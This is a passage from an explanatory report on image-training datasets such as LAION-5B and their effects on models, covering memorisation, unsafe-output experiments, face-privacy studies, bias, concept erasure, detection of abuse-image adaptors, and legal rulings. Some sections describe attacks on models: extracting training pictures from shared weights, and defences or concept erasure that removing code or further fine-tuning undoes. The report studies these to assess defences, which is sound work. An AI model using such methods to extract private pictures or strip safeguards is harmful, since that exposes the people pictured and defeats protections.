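Later researchers have looked for other causes of memorisation. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) summarises this work and reports that the captions used in training have a strong effect. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models tend to memorise typical examples of a kind, though one might expect unusual pictures to be the most exposed.

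Many descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are personalised models, which somebody has trained further on a small set of pictures, such as one artist's work or one person's face. *Leveraging Model Guidance* reports recovering training pictures from models of this kind that people had shared online. Some proposed defences change how the model generates a picture, but these did not help, because an attacker who has the weights can leave the defence out.

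A person may be able to find out whether a model was trained on their picture without extracting the picture from it. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise added to a picture a little better for pictures it was trained on than for similar ones it was not, and *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes several attempts to use this difference as a test. Such a test could in principle reveal something about the training data after a dataset has gone offline. For a single picture among billions, though, the difference is likely to be small, and a negative result would be weak evidence that the picture was not in the training data.

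The cleanest way to isolate a picture's effect is to compare models trained with and without it. Carlini and colleagues did this on a small scale with 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, so each picture was in the training data of about eight models. This was feasible because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. They were also free to publish the 1,280 pictures they recovered, even though the source of CIFAR-10 had been retracted nearly three years before.

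## Experiments on what changing the data does to a model

An audit can show that a dataset contains a certain kind of picture, but not how such pictures affect a model trained on it. To find that out, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data, as Carlini and colleagues did on a small scale with CIFAR-10. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images and counted how many unsafe images each version produced.

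### One generator, seven datasets

The generator, PRX-1.2B, has 1.2 billion weights. Its main training data was 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators rather than taken from the web. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, hate, self-harm, and weapons or drugs, so it flags many pictures that are legal.

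The researchers left every flagged image out of one dataset. In two others, they repeated flagged images until those images made up 5% of one dataset and 9.6% of the other. Three more datasets were smaller, with 1 million or 100,000 images. The researchers trained every model for 100,000 steps with the same settings.

Each finished model then received 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts, which were intended to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers judged the resulting images. The table gives LlavaGuard's figures.

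| Training images | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images and then levelled off. The share mattered more than the number of unsafe images. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 7.94 million images, but 26.2% when mixed into 1 million.

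Repetition might explain part of that difference. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training used each image about three times in the larger dataset and about 26 times in the smaller one. The researchers therefore trained another model for twice as long on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images. Its unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%. This suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than repetition, although the test was a single training run.

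With harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, whatever its training data. The training data changed that rate only when the prompts were adversarial. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so they resemble what some people type.

Including the flagged images in training raised the share of unsafe output by about four percentage points, from 16.6% to 20.6%. Friedrich and colleagues instead compare the 20.6% with the 1.2% of training images that were unsafe, and describe this as a "17-fold amplification". That is misleading, because nine-tenths of the prompts asked for unsafe pictures and the model trained without any flagged images still produced 16.6% unsafe output.

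That four-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers trained five versions of each model from different random starting points and tested each version five times. The lowest result for the 1.2% model was 20.6%, and the highest for the 0% model was 20.1%. The published results seem to contain a copying error, since the first row and first column are identical for both models, but leaving those figures out does not change the conclusion. The other three classifiers also rated the 0% model safer than the 1.2% model, although their estimates of how much of its output was unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

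Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on the quality of ordinary pictures, but it left most of the unsafe output in place. Even after the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. They also trained a model on 1.5 million real pictures from MONET, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged, and 23.1% of its output was unsafe. They conclude that the generator can probably combine things it learned from harmless pictures into an unsafe one.

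### A few thousand images among billions

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, and people disagree about whether so few images could affect a model. The experiment gives some support to those who doubt it. If the share of such images matters more than their number, 3,226 entries among 5.85 billion should have very little effect. They make up about 0.00006% of the dataset, and the lowest nonzero share that Friedrich and colleagues tested was about 11,000 times greater.

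The researchers fitted a curve to their results. With $p$ as the percentage of unsafe training images and $q$ as the percentage of unsafe output, it is

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve predicts roughly one extra unsafe picture in a million for Thiel's 3,226 entries. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, and the researchers offer the curve only as a description of their own results.

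The calculation may also measure the wrong thing. A few thousand pictures are a tiny part of a dataset but could be a large part of the training data on a rare subject. Developers trained models on selected parts of LAION-5B, where the share of such pictures could have been higher or lower than in the whole dataset. A model is also more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times. The kind of picture matters too. In the experiment, nudity accounted for more than twice as much of the increase in unsafe output as weapons and drugs, although it made up 27.9% of the flagged images and they made up 37.5%.

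Friedrich and colleagues write that they "did not, and could not legally, train or evaluate on" illegal images, and they warn readers not to treat the results as evidence about whether any model produces such images. A direct test would require training a model on abuse images, so experiments may never settle the dispute.

The results do weaken the hope that removing abuse images from the training data would make a generator unable to produce new ones. A model trained without any flagged pictures could still produce unsafe ones, as Thiel had suspected for abuse images in particular.

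### Were the pictures of people needed?

Two groups measured how much accuracy a model loses when its training data leaves out people who had not consented. A small loss would make leaving them out easier to justify to developers.

For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues looked for faces in the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. Amazon's face detector drew boxes around the faces, and paid online workers corrected the boxes. The researchers found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane's face-analysis models had found people in only 83,436 images of a slightly smaller set, so the models had missed most images with faces.

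The researchers trained 15 kinds of image classifier on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with grey boxes over the faces. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the originals, 69.4% with blurring and 69.1% with grey boxes. When the models were allowed five guesses per picture instead of one, the averages were 89.1%, 88.6% and 88.4%.

Blurring reduced accuracy most for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. On the five-guess test, accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. Blurring made little difference when the researchers adapted the models to other tasks, such as recognising scenes or finding people in a photograph.

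Blurring faces protects people only weakly, however. Yang and colleagues caution that height or clothing can still identify someone, and that a reverse image search may find the original photograph.

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a dataset of 1.44 million pictures without people. They started with the same 100 million Flickr items that IBM and the University of Washington had used for face datasets. They kept pictures whose licence required only credit, used software to discard those showing people, and took no more than 80 from any photographer. Paid annotators then looked for remaining people, names, number plates and offensive content.

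PASS has no labels, so a model trains on it by self-supervision, for example by learning to recognise that two crops come from the same picture. Researchers can then adapt the model to a particular task with a smaller labelled dataset. Asano and colleagues compared PASS with ImageNet and with a version of ImageNet from which software had removed the people. The last two rows of the table give average precision and the others give accuracy, all in per cent.

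| Task | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Identifying plant specimens | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Identifying flowers | 90.2 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Sorting CIFAR-10 pictures | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Finding people in pictures | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Estimating body poses | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

PASS did much worse than ImageNet on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has an advantage there because it covers all ten CIFAR-10 categories. The lack of people in PASS does not explain the gap, since removing people from ImageNet lowered its score by less than a point. In the cleanest comparison, Asano and colleagues built a second version of PASS in the same way but left people in. More than half of its pictures showed someone, yet most scores stayed within two points of those for the original PASS.

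Removing pictures of people reduced accuracy more for models that learned from ImageNet's labels. Their accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.1% on ImageNet's own test and from 51.5% to 40.0% on scenes. One likely reason is that categories such as clothing lost many of their examples.

These experiments suggest that developers could have trained many object-recognition models on images without identifiable people. They provide little evidence about face recognition, where the faces were the reason for collecting the pictures. They also don't cover image generators. PASS has no captions, and a generator trained without pictures of people presumably could not draw them.

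### Models trained on the two LAION datasets

An earlier audit by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues found more hateful captions in LAION-2B-en than in the smaller LAION-400M. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) then compared 14 existing models, each trained on one of the two datasets. The models came from OpenCLIP, a collection of open versions of CLIP. Only three designs had a version trained on each dataset.

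The researchers tested the models on portraits of 597 people, who had agreed to be photographed and had been paid. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model chose the best of eight captions: "a photo of a human being", or the equivalent for an animal, three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person. The table shows how often the models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en chose "criminal" for men.

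| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14, the largest | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% |
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% |

The rise occurred in the largest model, but the other two designs changed in the opposite direction. In that model, the probability of "suspicious person" also fell by 65 percentage points for Black men, so one insulting label had mostly replaced another. The probability of "human being" barely changed for Black men but fell by 56 points for white women.

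The datasets and models also differed in ways other than size. LAION had filtered the larger dataset less strictly. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size, the software that splits text into units, and the number of passes through the data probably influenced the results too. The models' names suggest that those trained on LAION-2B-en processed about 32 to 34 billion examples, compared with roughly 13 billion for those trained on LAION-400M.

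Birhane and colleagues also concede that a different choice of labels or models could reverse the results, but they attribute the harm to dataset scaling. Three pairs of models are not enough evidence for that claim. *Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation's press release for the study, goes even further, stating that a larger dataset makes a model more likely to label people of colour as criminals. The study does show that adding more web data does not reliably prevent such labels.

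Other comparisons found more bias in models trained on larger datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites a test in which replacing LAION-400M with a larger dataset doubled a measure of gender skew. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more its judgements of faces resembled human prejudices.

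Friedrich and colleagues built their own datasets, so they could vary size separately from content. When they kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2%, increasing the dataset from 1 million to 8 million images made no significant difference to unsafe output. They measured unsafe output rather than bias, and used much smaller datasets, but testing whether size itself increases bias requires the same design.

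### Removing something from a finished model

Retraining a model without the unwanted data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change a finished model. Machine unlearning tries to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. For image generators, the usual form is concept erasure, which suppresses a subject such as nudity. One common method takes a prompt that names the subject and briefly trains the model to respond as it would to a neutral prompt.

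Concept erasure takes far less computation than full retraining, and the developer does not need to find the pictures the model learned the subject from. But suppressing a subject is different from removing a particular photograph's influence, so someone who wants a portrait removed from a model cannot assume that concept erasure has done it.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes concept unlearning as the main technique for making open image generators safer, because users can easily remove filters outside the model. Civitai uses a form of it in its online generator. The paper also cites several studies that found weaknesses in the technique when users have the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least prevent users from training the erased subject back in.

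Friedrich and colleagues tested a related approach. They used SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, as the encoder that interprets a generator's prompts. With filtered training images, 14.7% of the output was unsafe using ordinary CLIP, compared with 9.6% using SafeCLIP. The researchers chose the encoder before training began, so this was not a repair to a finished generator.

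They also tried a simple change after training. They estimated the direction in the encoded prompts that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, then removed it. This did not reduce unsafe output, which was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it.

SafeCLIP's protection also weakened when the researchers trained the generator a little more, using about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. Unsafe output rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with the standard encoder. The generator with SafeCLIP was still the safer of the two, but it was now less safe than the standard one had been before the extra training.

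Part of this rise may reflect better pictures, since the researchers suggest that more realistic output is more likely to count as unsafe. Even so, the rise happened without anyone trying to defeat the protection. Erasure and safer encoders can reduce unsafe output, but a developer who releases the weights cannot rely on the reduction lasting.

### Testing without making an image

Developers normally check a safeguard by prompting the model and looking at what it produces. Testing for abuse images this way is illegal in the United States and several other countries. Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed a test that produces no images. It examines LoRA adaptors, small files that people share to adapt a generator to a particular subject or style.

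The test, called Gaussian probing, gives the adapted generator random noise without a prompt. The generator begins its usual process of removing the noise, and software records the activity in its inner layers but never turns the result into a picture. It repeats this with different noise and averages the records:

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar H(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adaptor, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, and $\bar H$ is the generator's average internal activity while processing that sample. A classifier then learns from known examples which averages are typical of harmful adaptors.

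The team tested the method on adaptors that offenders had specialised for abuse images. Authorised organisations held these files, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. There were 18 adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the later SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, another open generator. The method identified all of them, each time using a classifier that had not been trained on that adaptor.

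MIT's announcement, which WebWire carried in July 2026 as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, called the method 100 percent accurate. That was the result for these 126 adaptors, but the samples are small. Even if the 18 adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were a random selection, the method could be missing up to 15% of such adaptors, at 95% confidence, and the same calculation for FLUX.1-dev gives a limit of 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the results do not establish near-perfect detection in practice.

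False alarms would also be a problem for a large platform. For FLUX.1-dev, the method wrongly flagged 4.2% of adaptors trained on harmless content. At that rate, a platform that received 100,000 harmless adaptors would get about 4,200 false alarms, and its staff could not lawfully check them by generating images.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) classify adaptors without running the image generator. Their software reads an adaptor's weights and extracts the direction of the strongest change in each layer. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method on 300 harmless adaptors trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier separated the age groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Age was a legal stand-in for abuse imagery, so the result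 does not show how well the method would detect adaptors made to produce such images.

MIT's announcement also described Gaussian probing as a way to determine whether a model can produce abuse images. The paper claims only that the method can detect whether somebody trained an adaptor directly on such material. The method does not cover harmful abilities that arise from combining adaptors, and the paper leaves open whether a similar test could work on a base model. The method therefore cannot show whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce abuse images on its own, or whether the images in LAION-5B contributed to that ability.

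## What courts and regulators have decided

US regulators have made several companies delete AI models because the companies had obtained or kept the training data unlawfully. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first used the remedy in 2019. As Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from consumer information it had collected without the necessary notice and consent.

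The first important order about photographs followed in 2021. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing pictures. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* points out that the order also covered face embeddings. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

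Everalbum built its training sets by combining users' faces with faces from publicly available sources, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse*. The order therefore covered models trained partly on public pictures, but only because the training sets also included users' pictures. A company that had trained only on the public pictures would not have broken a promise to the people shown in them.

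Later orders followed the same logic. Locke Lord's *FTC Equitable Remedies* (2024) describes a 2023 order requiring Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, to delete improperly collected biometric data and the AI tools built with it. In 2024 the FTC ordered X-Mode Social, a seller of location data, to delete its "data products", a term that included models.

None of these orders is known to have covered a model trained on a withdrawn public dataset, probably mainly because the FTC's easiest cases are about deception, where a company tells its customers one thing and does another. The people in MS-Celeb-1M were not Microsoft's customers in this context, and nobody had told them anything. The FTC could instead argue that using their faces was unfair, as it did against Rite Aid, but Locke Lord notes that unfairness is harder to prove. An order would also bind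 only the company it named. If the FTC had ordered Runway to delete Stable Diffusion 1.5, the copies on other people's computers would have remained.

Destroying a model may also be disproportionate. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate, and observes that regulators now also use it against AI that causes harm in use, regardless of how its makers got the data. If a model was trained on billions of pictures, a regulator would have to destroy the whole model over what might be a few thousand of them.

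The FTC now seems less inclined to order disgorgement. In 2026 it settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices, which according to its complaint included giving another company access to nearly three million users' photographs. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the settlement does not require anyone to delete data. Mark Meador, a commissioner, said the same day that the FTC had not ruled out any options but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC had already set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the order burdened innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The Rytr case was not about training data, but the two decisions make a new disgorgement order over web pictures look unlikely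 for now.

### Erasure under European law

The EU's GDPR applies whether or not anyone has broken a promise. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a photograph that a friend has posted on a public website, and anyone who processes that information needs a legal basis. People can demand erasure under Article 17, which LAION cited after its discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner.

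The GDPR also covers copies. An organisation that must erase personal data it has made public has to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 separately requires it to report the erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company with a customer list can meet these duties more easily than the publisher of a dataset that anyone could download anonymously. LAION could announce a deletion, but it had no list of downloaders to notify.

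Scientific research is also exempt, but only where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. LAION could hardly claim that removing one family photograph from 5.85 billion entries would do either.

The right to erasure extends to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people could not demand erasure from the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request.

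Under the Board's test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it. Both assessments must take into account all the means someone might reasonably use. The developer has to document why its model meets the test, and a regulator decides case by case.

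Stable Diffusion would not easily pass this test. Carlini and colleagues extracted training pictures from it, and anyone can repeat such an attack because the weights are public. Its makers could argue that the extraction rate was tiny. But the Board considers more than the average picture's likelihood of extraction, and a portrait that appears hundreds of times under the same caption is at much greater risk than the rest.

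The opinion then considers a model that was trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and its developer uses it, the unlawful training may make that use unlawful too, depending on the circumstances. If another company uses the model, that company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer got the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful. A developer that trained a model unlawfully on millions of faces could therefore keep it, provided the developer could show that none of the faces could be extracted from it.

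National regulators could still punish the training itself. The Board lists fines, temporary restrictions and deletion of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where partial deletion isn't possible, a regulator can order deletion of the entire dataset or of the model, if this is proportionate. Such an order is a European equivalent of disgorgement, though no regulator is known to have used it against an image generator trained on LAION-5B. The opinion guides regulators and does not bind courts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that AI developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

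Enforcement against a company outside Europe is harder still. Clearview AI had collected billions of images of faces from the web. In 2022 the French regulator fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. Clearview replied that it was not subject to the GDPR, and the following year the regulator fined it again for not complying with the order.

### Public pictures in American privacy law

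Most US state privacy laws would not give the people who appear in LAION-5B a right to make requests about their data. California's consumer privacy act, for example, excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. It can also cover information that the person disclosed to someone without restricting the audience and that the recipient then passed on.

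A résumé on an open web page clearly falls under the exclusion. A wedding guest's portrait on the photographer's blog probably does too, even though the guest did not publish it. The act also applies only to businesses above certain sizes, so it does not cover a nonprofit like LAION.

California has narrowed the exclusion for publicly available information so that it does not cover biometric information a business collects without a person's knowledge. The act may therefore apply to a face recognition company. Since 2025 the act has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. This resembles the European Board's position, but it helps only people whose information the act covers.

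### How the Illinois suits ended

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has no general exemption for public pictures. A private company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation. In 2020, Illinois residents sued under the act against IBM, which had compiled Diversity in Faces, and four companies accused of using the dataset.

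| Defendant | How the suit ended |
|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement |
| FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement |
| Microsoft | Judgment for Microsoft, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for Amazon, October 2022 |
| Google | Settled on undisclosed terms, October 2025 |

IBM argued that the Illinois law does not cover photographs, which the law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes. In 2020 the judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The law distinguishes a photograph from the measurements a computer takes from it. This ruling is the most useful part of the litigation for people in face datasets, since it means that a company can have the right to copy a picture and still need consent to measure the face in it. But it was an early ruling on whether the suit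 could continue, and the parties ended the case before anyone decided whether IBM had broken the law.

Microsoft and Amazon won because they had downloaded and examined the dataset outside Illinois, even though the residents were in the state. An Illinois statute applies only within the state unless it expressly says otherwise, and the biometric act does not, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits*. A judge dismissed the Google case on similar grounds in March 2024, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*. The plaintiffs amended their complaint and reached a settlement in October 2025. The court filing summarised in MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) does not include the terms.

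Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* calls the cases unique under the Illinois law because the plaintiffs did not allege any direct contact with the defendants. This is normal for web-scale datasets, where the company training the model is several steps away from the person in the picture. If each step can take place in a different state, a law that applies only within Illinois will rarely cover all of them.

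The suits did produce evidence that Harvey's search of research papers could not have found, since companies don't usually publish papers about datasets they have tried and rejected. Court documents showed that Microsoft and Amazon had each downloaded Diversity in Faces to see whether it would improve their products, and had decided against using it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022).

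### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found many of his photographs listed in a LAION dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it kept only a database of links to images on the public web, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke sued in Hamburg over one picture.

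LAION's answer accurately described the finished dataset, but not how it was made. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software had downloaded a preview of the picture from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption. The appeal court held that this download was a reproduction under German copyright law, made without permission from Kneschke or the agency. The case then depended on whether an exception allowed the download.

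German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. Both are based on a 2019 EU directive. Section 44b allows anyone, including companies, to mine works unless the copyright holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d covers research organisations with non-commercial aims, and copyright holders cannot opt out of it.

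The regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, relying on the research exception. It reasoned that making a dataset to give away is a non-commercial purpose, even if others then use it commercially (translated in Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The court did not decide whether section 44b also applied, although it leaned towards accepting a reservation of rights written in plain language.

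In December 2025 the appeal court reached the same result but found that both exceptions applied. According to a German Federal Court of Justice press release, translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal court reasoned that whether a picture and its caption match is itself information, so LAION's filtering was data mining, whether or not training a model would be. On the research exception, the court considered building the dataset a methodical step towards future knowledge. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but the court considered that inherent in publishing it openly.

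The stock agency's website had prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", but the appeal court held that Kneschke had not shown that software could read this sentence as a reservation in 2021. Lee and colleagues traced many CommonPool images to sites whose terms prohibit scraping. On the Hamburg reasoning, such terms would not have protected a picture in 2021 unless the owner could show that the software of the time could understand them. A robots.txt file would have been more likely to work. A developer downloading the same picture today might find it much harder to argue that software cannot understand the terms.

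Neither court decided whether anyone may train a commercial model on the images, and the research exception protects LAION, not the companies that used its list to download them. The case also concerned a photographer's copyright, which gives no claim to people who appear in a photograph taken by someone else.

The appeal court allowed a further appeal, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The Federal Court of Justice heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, agreed that the download was a reproduction. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, which needs large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, according to the news agency report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's argument seems stronger, because LAION repeated the comparison billions of times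 and produced a dataset.

The court has scheduled its decision for 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but that decision may not settle the dispute. After the hearing, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception.

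The Luxembourg court already has a related case, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google over its chatbot Gemini. In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But he added that the general data-mining exception usually covers training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the exception requires lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion isn't binding, though the court often follows such advice.

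### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Its most direct claim was that Stability had copied Getty's pictures to train the model. Cripps' *AI training on trial* explains that Getty could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom and dropped the claim. The High Court's order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty pursued the training claims up to closing submissions and "then abandoned" them. The judge, Joanna Smith, wanted that wording in the order so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on those claims.

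Getty was left with a narrower argument. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty said that the model was one because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures. On this view, it would not matter that the copying happened abroad. The judge rejected this argument in November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but said it had to be a copy, and the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* states the principle more generally, saying that something made using infringing copies does not thereby become an infringing copy itself.

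The judge's ruling is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' extraction of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, because they recovered only 94 and she was deciding about Getty's works on the evidence before her. For the same reasons, it is weak support for the broader claim that image models never contain copies.

A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion the same month about a language model, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. In its judgment, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that a model that has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them, even if they are spread across its weights and nobody can locate them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes how the court distinguished the first Hamburg decision on LAION. The Munich judges held that the data-mining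 exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not a copy that stays in the finished model.

Together, the German rulings would let LAION build its list but make a developer liable for a picture its model has memorised. That liability would probably help few photographers, since memorisation is rare, and it does not help a person whose picture the model learned from without memorising.

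Getty did win a limited finding of trade mark infringement, because some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains that the judge held Stability responsible, not the users who typed the prompts, because Stability had chosen the training data and built the system. Getty's wider claim that the trade marks' reputation had been damaged failed for lack of evidence.

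The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the infringing-copy point. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in November 2026, and no decision was known by early December. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, from Pinsent Masons, discusses the hearing. If Getty wins, a developer could not avoid liability in Britain simply by training its model abroad. If Getty loses, whether training without a licence infringes British copyright will remain an open question, as the University of London concluded, until somebody proves that such training happened in Britain or Parliament changes the law.

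Location had also decided the suits against Microsoft and Amazon. The Munich court recently gave it much less weight. On 31 July 2026 it prohibited the developer of an AI music generator from copying six listed songs, or only the refrain in one case, to train a model in the United States. Under the judgment, LG München I (2026), each violation can bring a penalty of up to €250,000. This first-instance ruling covers only the listed songs, so a photographer seeking the same kind of order would first have to know which developer had trained on which pictures.

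### What developers must disclose

Getty blamed its difficulties on the lack of transparency rules. In a statement printed by BusinessCloud, it said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing just one AI provider. Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models), including open ones, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

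In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks providers to name the large public datasets they used, list the main internet domains they scraped themselves, and describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. Providers need only give a general description of smaller ones. NudeNet, with 700,000 images, is 0.03% the size of LAION-5B's English part, so a developer who combined the two would not have to name NudeNet.

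Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, when the data were collected, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

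| Problem found by outsiders | Would a summary have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| A developer trained on LAION-5B | Yes, in the EU, and probably in California |
| LAION-5B contained abuse images | No |
| Tiny Images filed people under slurs | No |
| CommonPool contained résumés and passports | No |
| LAION-5B listed Brazilian and Australian children | No |
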